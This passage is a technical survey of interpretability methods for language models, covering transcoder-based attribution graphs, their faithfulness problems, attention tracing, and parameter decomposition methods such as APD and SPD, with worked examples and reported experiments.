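Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. If a node supplies half of a second node's input, and the second node supplies 60% of the output's input, the path through both counts for 30%. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

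A smaller graph explains less. The completeness score measures this as the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from latents and tokens still in the graph, with more weight on influential nodes. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

Researchers then group the remaining latents by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three into one group, called a supernode. These groups depend on judgement. One group for Michael Jordan included a latent that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

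Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. They change the activation of some latents, multiply the change by the decoder directions, and add the result to the outputs of the original MLP layers. If latent A activates latent B in the graph, reducing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the direct path between them is linear and the experiment also freezes the attention pattern. Researchers learn more by checking whether later effects, on the latents that B activates and on the model's output, also match the graph.

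Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The graph is therefore useful for predicting what an intervention will do, though its predictions get much worse many layers after the change. Setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues had to push them to negative multiples of their original activations, which never occur naturally. They suspect the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

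### Finding the capital of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin or worked out the state first.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas latents and the capital group together promoted "Austin". The Dallas latents also promoted "Austin" through a route that bypassed the Texas latents.

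Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the capital group almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In their most convincing experiment, they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated California latents taken from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some of them needed stronger interventions. The experiments show that the model can use an intermediate "state" step here, but not how much of the original answer depended on that step and how much on the shortcut.

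Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. These case studies are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but not of how common they are.

### Planning in models of different sizes

The same study found that Haiku sometimes represents a rhyme before it writes the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and the model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". In 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated latents for a different final word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

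Researchers outside Anthropic need public tools to check such results. In 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for this, *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built during a fellowship at the company. The version on PyPI computes graphs for models with trained transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users set latents to chosen values.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the library to study five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). They argue that finding the future word in the model's activations isn't enough, because the future output of a model that always produces the same token is predictable even though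 the model doesn't plan.

The simplest task uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" needs "an" instead of "a". The dataset has 353 answers that need "a" and 105 that need "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its graphs contained latents for "accountant" that fed into latents promoting "an".

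Setting the planned-word latents to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had correctly chosen it before. Multiplying the latents by five made "an" much more likely where it was correct but the models had missed it, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the results could be explained simply by overlap between the direction for "accountant" and the one for "an". They repeated the interventions with all the other latents frozen, so that only direct effects remained. These effects were much weaker and often went the wrong way, so most of the influence must pass through other latents, such as those that promote "an".

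The models did less planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model complete the couplet. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the original rhyme and boosted those for a new one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had, so the models planned forward but not backward.

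This differs from what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, possibly because Haiku is more capable. But the transcoders were different too, and a graph can't show a plan that the transcoder has no latents for. A similar problem came up in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. The interventions failed mainly because there were hardly any planned-word latents to change, which could be due to the models or the transcoders.

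Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, training a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The model turns each image into 256 tokens that can't be read like words, so they used maps of the image encoder's attention to see which parts of the picture each token drew on. They report that latents combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers. However, they ran their interventions on the model with the transcoders swapped in, so a successful intervention confirms that the graph describes this replacement model but provides little evidence about the original.

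### What changes when the target is a layer's output

The nodes of an attribution graph are still latents from a learned dictionary, but the dictionary is trained to reproduce a layer's input-output map. Training therefore favors latents that help predict the layer's output and does not favor including information that the layer ignores. Because the latents also replace the layer's nonlinearity, the direct connection between two of them is a fixed number that researchers can read from the weights.

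*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, goes further and calls the latents themselves input-invariant. The directions the latents read and write, and the connections between latents, don't vary with the input, but the latents' activations depend on it as much as an SAE's do.

Researchers still have to choose the dictionary's size, and latents still split. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents by hand undoes some of the splitting for a single prompt, but different prompts may activate different members of the same group, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

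Interference also reappears in the connections between latents. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 latents in the 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share connected latents that were never active together in this sample. Such weights probably never affect what the model does, although a larger sample might have revealed cases where they do.

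Attribution graphs avoid these weights by leaving out inactive latents. But some latents are inactive because others suppressed them, and these can be essential to the explanation. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" latents that are switched off by latents for familiar people and places. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which required them to already suspect what was missing.

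## Where a transcoder's account departs from the model

An attribution graph describes a replacement model on one prompt, with the transcoders' errors added back in and the attention pattern held fixed. The original model may compute the same output differently, and often the graph alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

### Error nodes

The error terms appear in an attribution graph as error nodes. They feed later latents but receive no input, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

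Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input is explained. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. It is stricter because errors compound along a path. If every node in a five-step chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence on the output traces back to the tokens.

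For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives about 0.60 and 0.40.

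Scores can be higher on small models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with their open-source library, *CLT-Forge*, and reported scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. They also tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

A transcoder that does well on average can still fail on a particular prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what set off the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and jailbreaks often use such text. Error nodes are probably one reason Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their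 prompts.

### The right output by another route

Error nodes show where an explanation is missing. But a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output perfectly and still be wrong about how the layer computes it, and error nodes don't show this.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of this, which he describes as very preliminary. The layer takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

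|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns these same units. Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with copies of a single point p, whose first three entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. The transcoder learned a new latent that responds to p and outputs all of p at once:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are learned constants. It did this because of the sparsity penalty. Handling p the way the layer does takes three active latents, while memorising it takes one. The latents for the three separate entries also shifted so that they no longer fired on p. Memorisation depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strong the penalty was. The layer itself treats p like any other input, so the new latent describes something the layer doesn't do.

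Checking the output on p wouldn't reveal the mistake. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the dot product on p is 3, the latent's activation is 1, and the output is exactly right. If the first entry is then lowered to 0.5, the layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1) for the first three entries. The latent's activation falls to 0.5, so if the other latents stay off, the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph for p would show every output depending on all three inputs, when each output in the layer depends on only one.

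Real models very likely memorise some of their training data too. A latent that fires on one famous passage could therefore accurately describe the model or be an artefact of training the transcoder, and reading the passages that activate it can't show which.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At p, the layer's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent's is all ones. Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training loss,

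‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²,

which researchers can estimate cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three entries remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can partly get around this penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative constants, which have steep slopes but are barely active. Superposition causes a more basic difficulty. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects its Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would copy this interference along with the mechanism. Researchers would therefore want a close but imperfect match, and nobody has shown how to tell how close it should be.

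Olah also notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far, because it has to reproduce the model's actual intermediate state after each nonlinear step. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit, because a latent can help produce the output of a layer whose input it never reads. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour.

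A simple example shows why sparsity would encourage this. Suppose one layer computes "A and B" and "C and D", and the next computes whether at least one of these is true. When only A and B are on, a faithful account needs two active latents, one in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder needs only the "A and B" latent, which can write the second layer's output as well as the first's. When all four inputs are on, the two early latents together write 2 to the second layer's output instead of 1, and a third early latent can subtract the excess, which brings the total to three active latents, the same as in the faithful account. Leaving out the second step never requires more active latents and often requires fewer. Some of the short paths that make cross-layer graphs easy to read may therefore be shorter than the paths in the model.

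### Other substitutes

Each transcoder latent reads one direction and writes one direction, so it is poorly suited to some computations. For example, a transcoder needs 20 latents to copy a layer that rotates activations within a ten-dimensional subspace. It needs two for each dimension because a ReLU passes only positive values, and ten of the 20 will usually be active.

Sparse mixtures of linear transforms use larger units. Each unit is a whole linear map with a gate that switches it on for some inputs:

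y = Σₜ gₜ(x) Uₜ Vₜ x,

where most of the gates gₜ are zero on any one input. A single unit can perform the whole rotation. The Mixture of Decoders applies a similar idea to the layer's output matrix, combining a few out of many possible matrices for each input. In both designs fewer units are active, but each is harder to interpret. Knowing when the rotation is switched on doesn't explain what it does to the ten directions it reads.

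Another option is to use the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error and can't reach the output by a different route from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on their measures than neurons did when weakly active neurons were set to zero. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and introduces a circuit-tracing method built on neurons. If neurons give equally small circuits, the case for transcoders depends more on whether their latents are easier to understand by enough to justify the risk of unfaithfulness.

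### Why a head attended where it did

None of these substitutes explains a head's choice of position, which is the part missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover it. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions: the query position, which is looking for information, and the key position, which may supply it:

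score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k.

If each residual stream vector is a sum of latents' directions plus a constant and an error, expanding the product gives one term for every pair of latents. Researchers can then sort these terms by size and examine the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", one group of heads first copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. These heads attended because latents for first names matched latents for titles that come before a name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents in those heads' score calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

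They also found a mechanism that the earlier graphs would have missed. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The latents feeding into the two answers from the "banana" token were similar and didn't clearly explain the different results. The answers differed because different heads carried the information. Some heads attend when two properties agree and others when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to turn the "yes" into a "no".

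The method explains each score separately, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 1, "Sally" receives 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 3, "Sally" receives 50%, although its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, but they have to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

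Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through attention heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. But the edges then pass through the original MLP layers and lose the linearity that transcoders provided, so an edge may be a poor guide to other prompts. The alternative is to train substitutes for attention layers as well. Anthropic's multitoken transcoders, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, do this by giving each latent its own mixture of the model's existing attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues found that errors built up across layers with this approach, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

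Error nodes also limited the method the researchers chose. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" latents, and that moving those latents changed the model's answer. They couldn't work out how the model had decided which option was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

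*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* addresses the same problem by splitting the query-key space of attention heads into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. In large language models, it identifies parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things go together.

### One prompt at a time

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how much it can matter that a graph covers only one prompt. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents on GPT-2 Small and studied the same year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied, with 1711 as the starting year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had earlier found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

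Goodfire built a graph for the starting year 1711, picked the latents with the strongest influence on the ten most likely answers, and measured what those latents promoted across about 100 different starting years. Many were clearly relevant. The most influential latents, often in late layers as expected, promoted larger numbers. Goodfire found them without the original study's laborious experiments.

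But the latents compared numbers less cleanly than the neurons had. The strongest input to the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. A second latent affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Goodfire suspects that many similar latents handle other narrow ranges, which a graph for 1711 wouldn't include. One fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it fired on the "and" in "pros and cons".

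It is unclear how much of this mismatch the transcoder causes. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt, while the earlier researchers had combined many, and it didn't intervene on the model to test whether the odd latents matter. The latents' effects also often did not match the text that activated them. The latent that promoted years above 60 did so whatever the starting year, but its examples suggested that it responded to the largest year in a sequence. A researcher relying on those examples would have described it as making the comparison.

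The fixed connections between latents could in principle give an account that covers all prompts, but they are obscured by interference weights and leave out everything that passes through attention. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided the interference by running all 10,000 possible sums and keeping only latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, latents for answers ending in 5 received input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

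Labelling the latents worked because the researchers could check every possible input. When they labelled the same latents from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a "6 + 9" latent for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal latents would be much harder to catch.

### How much interventions can confirm

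Ameisen and colleagues accept that a graph may be wrong, and treat it as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. These tests can be convincing. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the answer. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. The details fit less well. An answer of 98 suggests that the model added 9 to itself, but suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would give.

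An intervention may also succeed even when the transcoder's account of the layer is wrong. In Olah's toy model, suppressing the memorising latent would subtract p from the layer's output, and any later layers that use those three outputs would respond as the graph predicts, even though the original layer has no such unit. This kind of test shows what the model does with a direction but doesn't show how the layer produced it. Changing one of the three inputs and checking each output separately would reveal the mistake.

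In practice, the tests are coarser than this. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of latents, check whether other groups go up or down, and report the choice of layers that gives the largest effect. They also hold attention fixed, which hides any response from the heads. When Kamath and colleagues let attention respond, they had to intervene on more than twice as many heads to get the same effect, probably because later heads made up for the ones they had changed. Intervening on a graph's latents also cannot explain what its error nodes contain.

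In a more demanding check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the patched replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The mismatch grew quickly over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but on this check they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

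## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

A transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently, because its latents aren't constrained by the layer's weights. Parameter decomposition prevents this by using pieces of the network's weights as its units and requiring them to add up to the original weights.

### All the weights as one vector

Suppose we write out every number in every weight matrix of a network as one long list. A network with N weights becomes a single vector θ with N entries, which lives in what researchers call parameter space. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed writing this vector as a sum,

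θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each P is a parameter component, a vector the same length as θ. Training moves θ through parameter space, so they thought it natural to look for the network's mechanisms there too. A component can include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers.

For example, suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements this fact. Removing that vector from the weights changes the output on text that uses the fact and on no other text.

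Most ways of writing θ as a sum explain very little. Splitting the weights neuron by neuron gives an exact sum, but it is long and its parts are polysemantic. To choose between sums, Braun and colleagues used the minimum description length principle, under which the best description is the shortest. They wanted to minimise the average length, over the training data, of a description of what the network uses on each input.

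To describe one input, we list the active components. Naming one out of C takes log₂ C bits. We also need α bits for each rank-one piece of the component, to record how much it contributes. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and a matrix's rank is the smallest number of such pieces that add up to it. The total is

description length = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank),

where the sum runs over the active components and the rank counts pieces in all of a component's matrices.

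With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. Suppose α, the number of bits added per rank, is 8. If an input needs two rank-one pieces, describing them takes 36 bits as separate components and 26 as one merged component. If it needs only one of them, the separate piece takes 18 bits, while the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore saves 10 bits on inputs that need both and adds 8 on inputs that need one, so it is worthwhile only for pieces that are often active together. The value of α determines how finely the network is split. At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and at very large values only pieces that always act together are worth merging. Researchers still have to choose α, much as they have to choose the size of an SAE's dictionary.

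### Three requirements and a training step

Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It has three requirements, each with its own loss.

| Requirement | What should hold | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The components add up to the original weights | Squared difference between θ and the sum of the components |
| Minimality | A few components reproduce the output on any one input | Difference between the original output and the output with only the top components |
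| Simplicity | Each active component has low rank and spans few layers | Sum of λᵖ over the singular values λ of the active components, with p below 1 |

The singular values are the strengths of a matrix's rank-one pieces. Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly because rank only takes whole numbers, but minimising the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p, has a similar effect. With p = ½, the penalty is 1.41 for one piece of strength 2 and 2 for two pieces of strength 1.

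At the start of a training step, the researchers run the original network on a batch of inputs. For each output, they compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. To estimate how much that output would change without a component, they multiply the component's entries by the gradient and add up the products. They combine these estimates over all the outputs to get the component's attribution on each input.

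Next they keep only the components with the highest attributions, add them together, and run the network again with the sum as its weights. They fix the number of components for the whole batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Finally, they compare the new output with the original and adjust all the components to reduce the three losses.

Braun and colleagues use a counterexample to show that matching the output with a few components isn't enough. It starts with a set of expert networks, each good at one of the original's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it. One last component is the original weights minus all the experts. The components add up exactly to the original weights, and a single expert reproduces the output on any input, yet the experts may have nothing in common with the original's mechanisms. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues also want the output to stay the same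 after fully or partly ablating any combination of the inactive components. The experts fail this test, because restoring the last component without the other experts would drastically change the output. Checking every combination would take far too much compute, so APD relies on the attributions as an approximation.

### Features that share dimensions

The toy model of superposition shows how a split of the weights copes with overlapping features. The network compresses its input x with a matrix W and expands it again with the transpose:

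output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Take the case of three features in a plane, with the constants b set to zero. The columns of W are the arrows w₁, w₂ and w₃, 120 degrees apart, and W is the sum of three rank-one pieces:

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each piece reads one input feature and writes its arrow.

When only the first feature is on, the second and third pieces multiply zeros during compression. They still affect the expansion, because their arrows are not orthogonal to w₁. If we scale the second piece by m₂ and the third by m₃, the values before the ReLU are (1, −m₂/2, −m₃/2). For any m₂ and m₃ between 0 and 1, the ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0). We can therefore ablate the two unused pieces in any combination without changing the output, even though all three pieces share two dimensions.

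W has only two rows, so two rank-one pieces would also be enough to build it, and standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition never return more than two. But the output directions of those two pieces are at right angles, and no two of the arrows are, so at least two of the three features need both pieces. A method that looks for few active pieces per input must therefore allow more pieces than the matrix has dimensions.

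Braun and colleagues ran APD on a network with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in ten. In both, each column of W had a component pointing in almost exactly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996. But the components were about 11% too short in the small network and about 6% too short in the larger one. APD did not work on the small network without a special adjustment to the attributions.

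### Compressed computation and mechanisms across layers

The second toy model is the "compressed computation" network, whose single layer of 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. It has a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its task is to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some never become active. They found one component for each input, and it used the same neurons as the original network did for that input.

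To test the split, they ablated half of the components at a time. The output barely changed when they spared the components for the active inputs, and it changed a lot when they didn't. But some components also helped process a second input, so ablating them sometimes changed the output when it shouldn't have.

In a third model, the 50 neurons were spread over two layers. APD again found components for individual inputs, and these spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two inputs. Braun and colleagues also set one network's weights by hand so that it computed four trigonometric functions, each using ten neurons scattered across two layers. APD reproduced these functions almost perfectly, but this was an easier test of superposition because no two functions shared a neuron.

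### Why APD stayed with toy models

Each APD component can be as large as the network. Splitting a million weights into a thousand components could require storing a billion numbers, and in the worst case that count grows with the square of the network's size.

The attributions are also unreliable. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from component A and −3 from component B. The total is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient and both attributions are zero. But ablating B alone would raise the output to 2, so APD would be wrong to treat B as irrelevant.

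The worst problem in practice was choosing how many components to keep. In a real network nobody knows this number in advance, and APD found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. If the number is too high, APD spreads one input's computation over several components to fill the spare places. The simplicity loss also caused trouble because it shrinks the components, which then no longer add up to the original weights unless other components make up the difference.

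### Rank-one pieces and random masks

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with a direct test of what the network can do without. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and U_c the direction it writes. For a 1,000 × 50 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers, whereas a full-sized component takes 50,000. Since every subcomponent is already as simple as a matrix can be, SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss. Mechanisms of higher rank, or ones that span several layers, appear as groups of subcomponents that are active together. Researchers have to assemble these groups afterwards, which was easy in the toy models because they knew what to expect.

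Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. An importance of 0 means that one can ablate it completely without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that one can't ablate it at all. Measuring this directly would take too much compute, so a very small MLP for each subcomponent learns to predict it from one number, the dot product of V_c with the incoming activation. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

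m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere between g and 1.

Training combines four losses. The first makes the subcomponents add up to the weights. The second and third compare the network's output with and without the masks. One masks every layer at once, and the other masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The fourth penalises the sum of gᵖ for some positive p, which pushes every importance g towards zero unless the output gets worse.

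In the example of the neuron that receives +2 from A and −3 from B, if the predicted importance of both is 0, their masks vary independently between 0 and 1. The neuron then wrongly switches on whenever 2m_A is larger than 3m_B, which happens in a third of random draws, so the output losses push B's importance up. Once it reaches 2/3, B always contributes −2 or less, and the neuron stays off whatever A's mask is. A's importance is still 0 at that point, whereas APD's gradients gave zero for both A and B.

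### What SPD recovered

On the toy models of superposition, SPD's subcomponents matched the columns of W in direction to three decimal places and in length to within about 1%. The results also held across random seeds, and SPD needed less tuning.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a harder test for feature splitting, which can affect even a simple linear map in a transcoder. Braun and colleagues had argued that parameter components wouldn't split this way, because they have to add up to the same weights. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, between the compression and the expansion.

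The three arrows show why this matrix shouldn't be split by feature. The pieces ⅔w₁w₁ᵀ, ⅔w₂w₂ᵀ and ⅔w₃w₃ᵀ add up to the 2 × 2 identity. But when only the first feature is on, the first piece returns only two thirds of its arrow, and the other two supply the rest. All three pieces are necessary on that input, whereas an ordinary two-piece split never needs more than two.

SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix of the five-feature network. It used five for W and two for the identity matrix, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. In the 40-feature network, it used 40 for W and ten for the identity matrix. APD failed on these networks.

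For compressed computation, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, so they form one component of rank 50. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD got this wrong because of a badly chosen number of active components. They admit they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right.

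SPD is also sensitive to one of its settings, the weight on the importance loss. If the weight is too low, one input activates many subcomponents. If it is too high, the output matrix splits into roughly one piece per input, much like APD's result. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognise the bad setting because the importances fell well below 1 and the output errors grew. For real language models, they suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and checking that SPD recovers it.

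SPD also handled two- and three-layer versions of the model, the larger with 102 inputs and 17 neurons in each layer. Tuning problems had limited APD to two layers. But SPD's results for these deeper models varied with the random seed.

### An induction head and two facts in GPT-2

By November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) had extended SPD to attention layers. The small MLPs that predict importance use the activation at only one token position, which is a problem for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but an MLP given the same activation at both positions must assign them the same importance. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the prediction could also depend on other tokens.

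They first trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. A special token appears at a random place in each sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends back to it and records what came before. In the second layer, the final token finds the position with that record and copies the token there. Heads that do this second step are called induction heads.

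SPD found this circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at once, probably because it has to carry the identity of one out of 128 tokens. Eleven is too few for most of them to represent a single token, so this part remains hard to interpret. The decomposed model's attention in the first layer also differed noticeably from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The difference may be harmless, since the task depends on attention at only one position in each layer, but it shows that a decomposed model can closely reproduce the original's output without reproducing its internal computation.

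Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Two sentences use little of the model, so training could turn the unused subcomponents into a new, smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, they replaced only some layers at a time, so that no subcomponent could depend on the others being present.

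They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original model made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and hardly affected the other. For Bryant, removing both directions worked best. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

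Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts. The edit may instead stop the model from recognising the name. The question about golf doesn't settle this, because it doesn't contain "Woods" and so wouldn't activate a subcomponent that reads that token. To find out, one would have to ask the edited model other questions about Woods. Christensen and Smith also cite earlier work showing that researchers can edit a fact at a place where the network doesn't store it.

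Decomposing a model only for chosen inputs saves a lot of compute, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) develops this idea into a standalone method.

### Do trained networks have such mechanisms?

If researchers are right about which mechanisms the toy networks use, the results show that these methods can recover them. For compressed computation, they may have been wrong. Bhagat and colleagues not only traced the network's performance to the accidental mixing in its targets, but also found that the directions its neurons learned were concentrated in a subspace that depends on this mixing. The neurons may therefore be mainly reproducing the mixing, in which case "one function per input" describes the network poorly.

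Braun and colleagues had chosen the name "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. The SPD paper kept the model as a test and referred readers to the criticism. The closest thing to a reply is the later version of the model trained on the fourth power of the errors, which would make a better test.

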